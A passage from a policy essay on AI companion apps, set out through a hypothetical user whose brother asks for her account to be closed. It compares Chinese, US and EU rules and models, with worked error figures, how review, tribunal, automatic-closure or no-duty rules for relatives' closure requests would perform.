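2. **Suspend, the same day.** It blocks the account, stops any renewal it controls and stops using her chats for training. She should not be able to lift the block with one click.
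3. **Offer an export, by 3 March.** She gets a link to her chats and saved memories that works without reopening the companion. If she lives with someone who controls her, she can decline it or choose a safer time.
4. **Check for holds, by 5 March.** A trained person looks for court orders, likely claims, safety flags and warnings such as her brother's email. If the provider has to keep something, it restricts that part and deletes the rest.
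5. **Wait, until 15 March.** She can keep her data by replying to a message. Because European law forbids undue delay, she can also skip the wait, unless the provider has reason to think that someone else is directing her.
6. **Delete, on 15 March.** The provider ends the contract if it is still running, erases the chats, memories and uploaded files, and tells its suppliers to do the same. Backups expire on their usual schedule.
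7. **Confirm, by 1 April.** It writes to an address that only she uses, listing what it has erased, what it has kept and why. If the backups last for 90 days, it gives her the date, 13 June.

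## What current laws require and how a new duty could be written

Few laws would require Mara's provider to follow a timetable like this one. China has some of the most detailed rules on AI companions, but even those don't give her brother a way to close her account.

### China's interim measures

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation by another law firm, City-Yuwa. The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's character and way of talking and offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or teaching tools unless these also offer continuing emotional interaction.

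Article 19 requires providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to stop, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids them from continuing the conversation to keep her there. The "one more thing" hint that De Freitas and colleagues tested would break this rule. But Article 19 covers ending a session and doesn't set out how a user closes her account. Article 16 is more useful for closing an account, because it requires providers to let users copy and delete their chats.

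Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 bars providers from aiming to addict users or replace their social lives. Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, so Mara would see two in a five-hour session. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also remind her prominently that software is writing the replies. She already knows that, and there is little evidence that on-screen warnings work, so the ban on cultivating dependence probably helps her more than the reminders.

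The rules for a crisis are stronger. Under Article 12, providers must require users to register and give their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the software to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

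CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* explains that the December 2025 draft told providers to guide older users towards naming an emergency contact, whereas the final version asks for a contact from users of any age. The draft, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* discusses, also required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis. Article 13 no longer mentions this. The final rules therefore involve relatives more often and perhaps the provider's staff less often, which is worse for anyone who fears their emergency contact.

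No article lets a relative have an adult's account closed. The closest is Article 21, which requires providers to accept complaints and reports from the public, publish their procedure and a deadline for replying, and tell the complainant the result. Mara's brother could use this channel and expect an answer, but the provider would not have to do what he asked. It also could not send him her chats, because Article 16 forbids giving them to third parties unless another law allows it or the person with rights over the data clearly agrees. Article 24 requires a provider that finds a serious safety risk in its service to take steps such as restricting functions or suspending the service, but it is aimed more at faults in the product than at one customer's habits.

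The measures give special protection to minors and older people, and Mara is neither. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that classifying vulnerable users by age is too narrow and propose considering mental state as well. That would reach more people at risk, but providers would have to assess everyone's mental state to find them.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a punishment, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (a little under $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. Regulators can also order it to stop the service, which a large company would fear far more. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the rules target emotional dependence itself, regardless of whether a chatbot writes anything harmful. Two of the largest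 platforms withdrew their custom companions rather than keep running them under the new rules. Anyone drafting a duty elsewhere should consider that a company that can't tell how much dependence is too much may remove the product for everyone.

### State laws in the United States

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compared the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. According to 辛, the American laws let adults decide how close they get to an AI and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm.

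New York's law, passed in 2025, requires companion operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during long ones, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. California's SB 243, passed later that year, requires operators to have a protocol to stop companions from producing content about suicide and self-harm. It requires reminders every three hours to take a break only for minors, so Mara, who is 34, would not get them. Anyone injured by a violation of the California law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

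Neither law, as passed in 2025, gives relatives a way to have an adult's account closed. Both instead require the software to refer a user in danger to a crisis service during the conversation. The provider could read the brother's email, do nothing and still comply with either law, as long as its software properly handled any crisis in the chats. The email might still count as notice to the provider in a negligence claim.

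JCOTS names Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington as states that modelled proposals on California's SB 243. Most of these proposals require disclosure that the chatbot isn't human, a crisis protocol and annual safety reports, with enforcement by the attorney general. These shared provisions don't cover requests from an adult's relatives, though an individual state may have added one that does. The most demanding provisions, such as limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards, protect minors, partly because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

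The JCOTS options would do more for adults in Virginia. They include a break reminder every two hours for all users, a summary of use after each session, and a ban on designs that make deleting an account harder than keeping it. They would apply to every kind of AI chatbot, including general assistants. One of the two Virginia bills JCOTS studied would have allowed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The legislature has passed neither bill. JCOTS also warns that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce laws like these.

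### Federal proposals for a duty of care

Congress has not passed a chatbot law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) calls for a duty of care that would make companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, but only harm to minors. Companies would have to test their chatbots and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, noting that large AI companies have kept only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

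Most of the bills are limited to protecting minors. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) describes a July bill that would bar features designed to make minors emotionally dependent. The Kim–Husted bill, announced two days later, would forbid chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using companions, but it would also affect adults, because every user would need an account with a verified age.

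A Senate draft from September is broader. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The blocking power is meant for dangerous releases and would do little for one adult who can't leave her AI companion. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if a state gave relatives a right to a review, they might lose it.

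Industry and its allies object more to particular rules than to safety in general. Ambrose (2026), writing for a technology policy think tank in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but opposes blanket bans and age verification. Ambrose also warns that companies will struggle with a different law in each state, a reasonable concern given that Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 bills in 37 states this year. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also trying to write rules that exempt some of their key products. Through similar lobbying, the industry won exemptions from SB 243 for smart speakers and video games, after which many of the groups that had supported the bill withdrew their support.

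### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Mara is therefore unlikely to benefit before 2028.

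The Act would strengthen several arguments she could already make. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision in the law itself, not only in the Commission's guidance. The test for vulnerable consumers would also change to let a court consider any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. A recent bereavement might qualify, though ordinary loneliness might not.

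Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Existing EU law has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, and an app whose users talk mainly to software may not be one. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the consultation that existing law already addresses these harms. The possible gap in coverage for such apps weakens that argument.

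The parts most useful to Mara would be those that help her leave. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every online subscription would need a termination button, that consumers could cancel online in a few clicks, and that they would keep a right to reach a human. Unlike the withdrawal button, the termination button would still be available to Mara in month four. Services would also have to let people turn off features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Notifications and daily streaks are easy to turn off, but a companion's affection is harder because it may be both what keeps Mara talking and the service she paid for.

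Critics think the proposal is too weak. *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes one as saying that the Commission had chosen "to bow to the tech bros." *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a February paper by the digital rights group EDRi, calls for turning off by default features that encourage people to spend time or money. That would suit dependent users better than having to find a switch themselves.

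All of these tools belong to the consumer. They would help Mara leave, but her brother could not press the button for her.

### Four possible rules for relatives' requests

A legislature considering whether to give relatives more could choose among four rules. The fourth, no special duty, is roughly the current law in the places described here, although China requires an answer and negligence law may still apply.

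| Rule | Speed | Likely errors | Scope for abuse | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | Minutes | Closes every unfounded case | Very high | Nobody reads the chats, but the closure reveals that the account existed | Very low for the provider, high for users |
| Review within a deadline | Hours to two weeks | Some of both kinds | Moderate | Staff may need to see account records and occasionally chats | Moderate, and the provider pays |
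| Closure only by court or tribunal order | Weeks or months | Few wrong closures, many missed cases | Low | The chats may become evidence | High for the family and the state |
| No duty | None | Misses every case the provider chooses to ignore | Very low | No new intrusion | None directly |

Automatic closure also creates a privacy problem. A controlling partner could ask twenty companion apps to close a woman's account and learn which one she used by waiting to see which closure upset her.

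The first rule's main advantage is speed, which a relative who fears for someone's life will value highly. But closing the account is seldom the right response to an emergency, and if Mara has threatened to harm herself over losing her companion, closing it could increase the danger.

### A thousand requests

To compare the rules, suppose relatives of adult users send 1,000 requests, and 300 are well founded, meaning that closure would protect the user from serious harm and no milder step would.

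If 300 of 1,000 closure requests are sound, automatic closure would be right in 300 cases and wrong in 700. A reviewer who acts on 80% of the sound requests and 10% of the others would close 240 accounts rightly and 70 wrongly, and would miss 60 people who needed help.

A tribunal would be more accurate, but few families would use it. If one relative in five applied, and the tribunal granted 90% of well-founded applications and 2% of unfounded ones, it would close 54 accounts rightly and about 3 wrongly. In the other 246 well-founded cases, the account would stay open, mostly because nobody applied.

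| Rule | Closed rightly | Closed wrongly | Missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | 300 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Review | 240 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Tribunal | 54 | 3 | 246 | 249 |
| No duty | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Review is clearly the better option here, but nobody knows whether the figure of 300 is close to the real one. The next table changes only that figure.

| Well-founded requests in 1,000 | Errors: automatic | Errors: review | Errors: tribunal | Errors: no duty | Fewest errors |
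|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 101 | 12 | 10 | No duty |
| 100 | 900 | 110 | 86 | 100 | Tribunal |
| 300 | 700 | 130 | 249 | 300 | Review |
| 600 | 400 | 160 | 494 | 600 | Review |
| 900 | 100 | 190 | 738 | 900 | Automatic |

Review makes the fewest errors when between about 135 and 818 requests are sound. Below 135 the tribunal makes fewer, and below about 22 having no duty makes the fewest. If the only choice were between review and no duty, review would make fewer errors only if at least 112 requests were sound. With fewer than that, even a reviewer who acts on only one in ten unfounded requests closes more accounts wrongly than rightly, because so many requests are unfounded.

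The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the mix of requests. If the reviewer acted on 30% of unfounded requests instead of 10%, it would wrongly close 210 accounts and total errors would rise to 270, which is worse than the tribunal and only slightly better than doing nothing. A support team might well be this inaccurate, since trained raters with full written reports agreed only moderately on who was addicted.

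These totals also treat a wrong closure and a missed case as equally bad, which they probably aren't. With 300 sound requests, automatic closure beats review only if missing a sound case is more than 10.5 times as bad as closing an account wrongly. Users at risk of suicide need emergency help, which a provider can arrange without closing their accounts, so that risk doesn't justify such a high ratio. The tribunal beats review once a wrong closure is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a missed case, which seems plausible for a user who loses four months of shared history and the only company she has.

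This suggests dividing the decision. A provider could review requests quickly and use reversible measures, because a mistaken two-week suspension does much less damage than a mistaken closure. Permanently closing an adult's account against their wishes would require a court, a tribunal or someone who already has legal authority.

The example leaves out two complications. First, the rule would affect who sends requests. If automatic closure attracted another 500 requests from abusers and estranged relatives, it would wrongly close 1,200 accounts, while review would wrongly close 120. Second, many users would move to another app. If closure protected only half of the people it was meant to protect, review would leave 180 of the 300 unprotected and still wrongly close 70 accounts. That makes 250 errors, compared with 300 under no duty, so review would still be better, but by a much smaller margin.

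Review is also fairly cheap. If each review cost $50, 1,000 reviews would cost $50,000, or about $208 for each account rightly closed. If each tribunal case cost $2,000, the 200 applications would cost $400,000, or about $7,400 for each account rightly closed. The $50 and $2,000 prices are invented, but the real gap would probably also be large.

### What relatives would have to show

A review duty needs two thresholds, and the one for getting a review should be low. Mara's brother would give his name and contact details, something that identifies her account, and dated events he witnessed himself. A statement such as "She missed work from 3 to 14 March and told me she hadn't slept" would be enough. He should not have to send medical records or her chats, because a rule that rewarded him for doing so would encourage him to go through her phone.

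The threshold for restricting her account should be much higher. The provider would need a reasonable belief that she faces serious harm connected with the service, and at least one piece of evidence that did not come from him, such as her own reply, three abandoned attempts to cancel, or an existing safety flag. Staff should open chats only if she agrees or there are signs that someone's life is in danger, and the system should record each time they do.

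A relative who fears being identified could ask the provider to withhold his name, though it would be hard to hide his identity completely because Mara may recognise the events he describes. If the provider does restrict her account, it should normally tell her who complained, since she can't properly answer an anonymous accusation. The exception is when the relative shows that telling her would put him in danger.

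### Deadlines, notice and appeal

Reports about someone's life can't wait in the same queue as reports about missed work. The duty could set two timetables.

| Step | Danger to life | Other serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person reads the report | Within an hour | Within two working days |
| The user hears from the provider | At once, with crisis support | Within three working days |
| The provider decides | The same day | Within 14 days |
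| Strongest measure against the user's wishes | Calling the emergency services, and suspension only if the companion is adding to the danger | One suspension of up to 14 days |
| A different member of staff hears an appeal | Within a day | Within two working days |

A one-hour limit is demanding but realistic, since OpenAI aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts within an hour. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. A small companion-app company could not afford that alone, so the law should let companies share a reviewing service.

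Mara should get the notice inside the app, with the main allegations and an easy way to reply. Her brother should get the same letter whatever the provider finds, confirming that it will complete its review by a certain date. He would not learn the result, because that would reveal whether she has an account. This is a weakness if he suspects that nobody reviewed his request, so he should be able to complain to the regulator, which could inspect the file and tell him only whether the provider had followed the procedure.

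If the first appeal fails, an independent body should be able to lift the suspension. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms that remove content or suspend accounts to give reasons, hear complaints free of charge and cooperate with outside dispute bodies. Receiving reasons and having access to an outside body would be useful to a companion user, but the body's decision should bind the provider, which it does not under that Act. Regardless of any appeal, the suspension should end after 14 days unless a court extends it.

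### Penalties for false requests

The law should punish only people who lie. American copyright law has a comparable rule. Someone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright can owe damages to the user whose material was removed. Claimants rarely win such cases because it is hard to prove that the accuser knew the claim was false. It would also be hard to tell a brother who exaggerates out of fear from one who lies, so he should get the benefit of the doubt.

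A harsher rule could do more harm than good. Suppose a heavy fine for unfounded requests deterred 200 of the 700 in the earlier example, but also deterred 50 of the 300 relatives who were right. Wrongful closures would fall from 70 to 50, but the number of people missed would rise from 60 to 100, including the 50 whose relatives never made a request. Total errors would rise from 130 to 150.

Milder sanctions would deal with most misuse. After a warning, a provider could stop processing requests from someone who repeatedly sent baseless ones, as the Digital Services Act allows for notices about content. But it should still read them for signs of danger to life. If a controlling brother lied to cut his sister off from the app, she should be able to get a copy of his request to use in court.

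### Records and enforcement

For each request, the provider should record what it received, what it checked, whether anyone opened the chats, what it decided and why. Two years would be a sensible time to keep this record, because an injured person normally has two years to sue in California. Each provider should also publish yearly totals of requests, restrictions and successful appeals. JCOTS recommends annual reports on users' complaints and a review of the law after a year. A similar approach would be especially useful here because the totals would give legislators their first real evidence of how many requests are sound. They could then tighten or repeal the duty.

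In Europe, the data protection authorities are the best candidates to enforce a review duty. They already handle complaints from individuals and can inspect files that the complainant isn't allowed to see, although consumer authorities would be better placed to deal with manipulative design. An American state would probably have to use its attorney general, with a small specialist unit to handle these cases separately from other consumer complaints. Fines should depend on turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 million, the Digital Fairness Act's maximum of 6% would be $3 million, about a hundred times the largest fine in China's measures.

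In the United States, a law ordering providers to cut off adults at a relative's request would also invite the First Amendment objection that OpenAI raised in Doe's case. A duty to read the request, ask the user and give reasons would be easier to defend, because the state would not be deciding who may talk to a chatbot. The law should therefore require providers to review these requests but let them decide whether to suspend the account.
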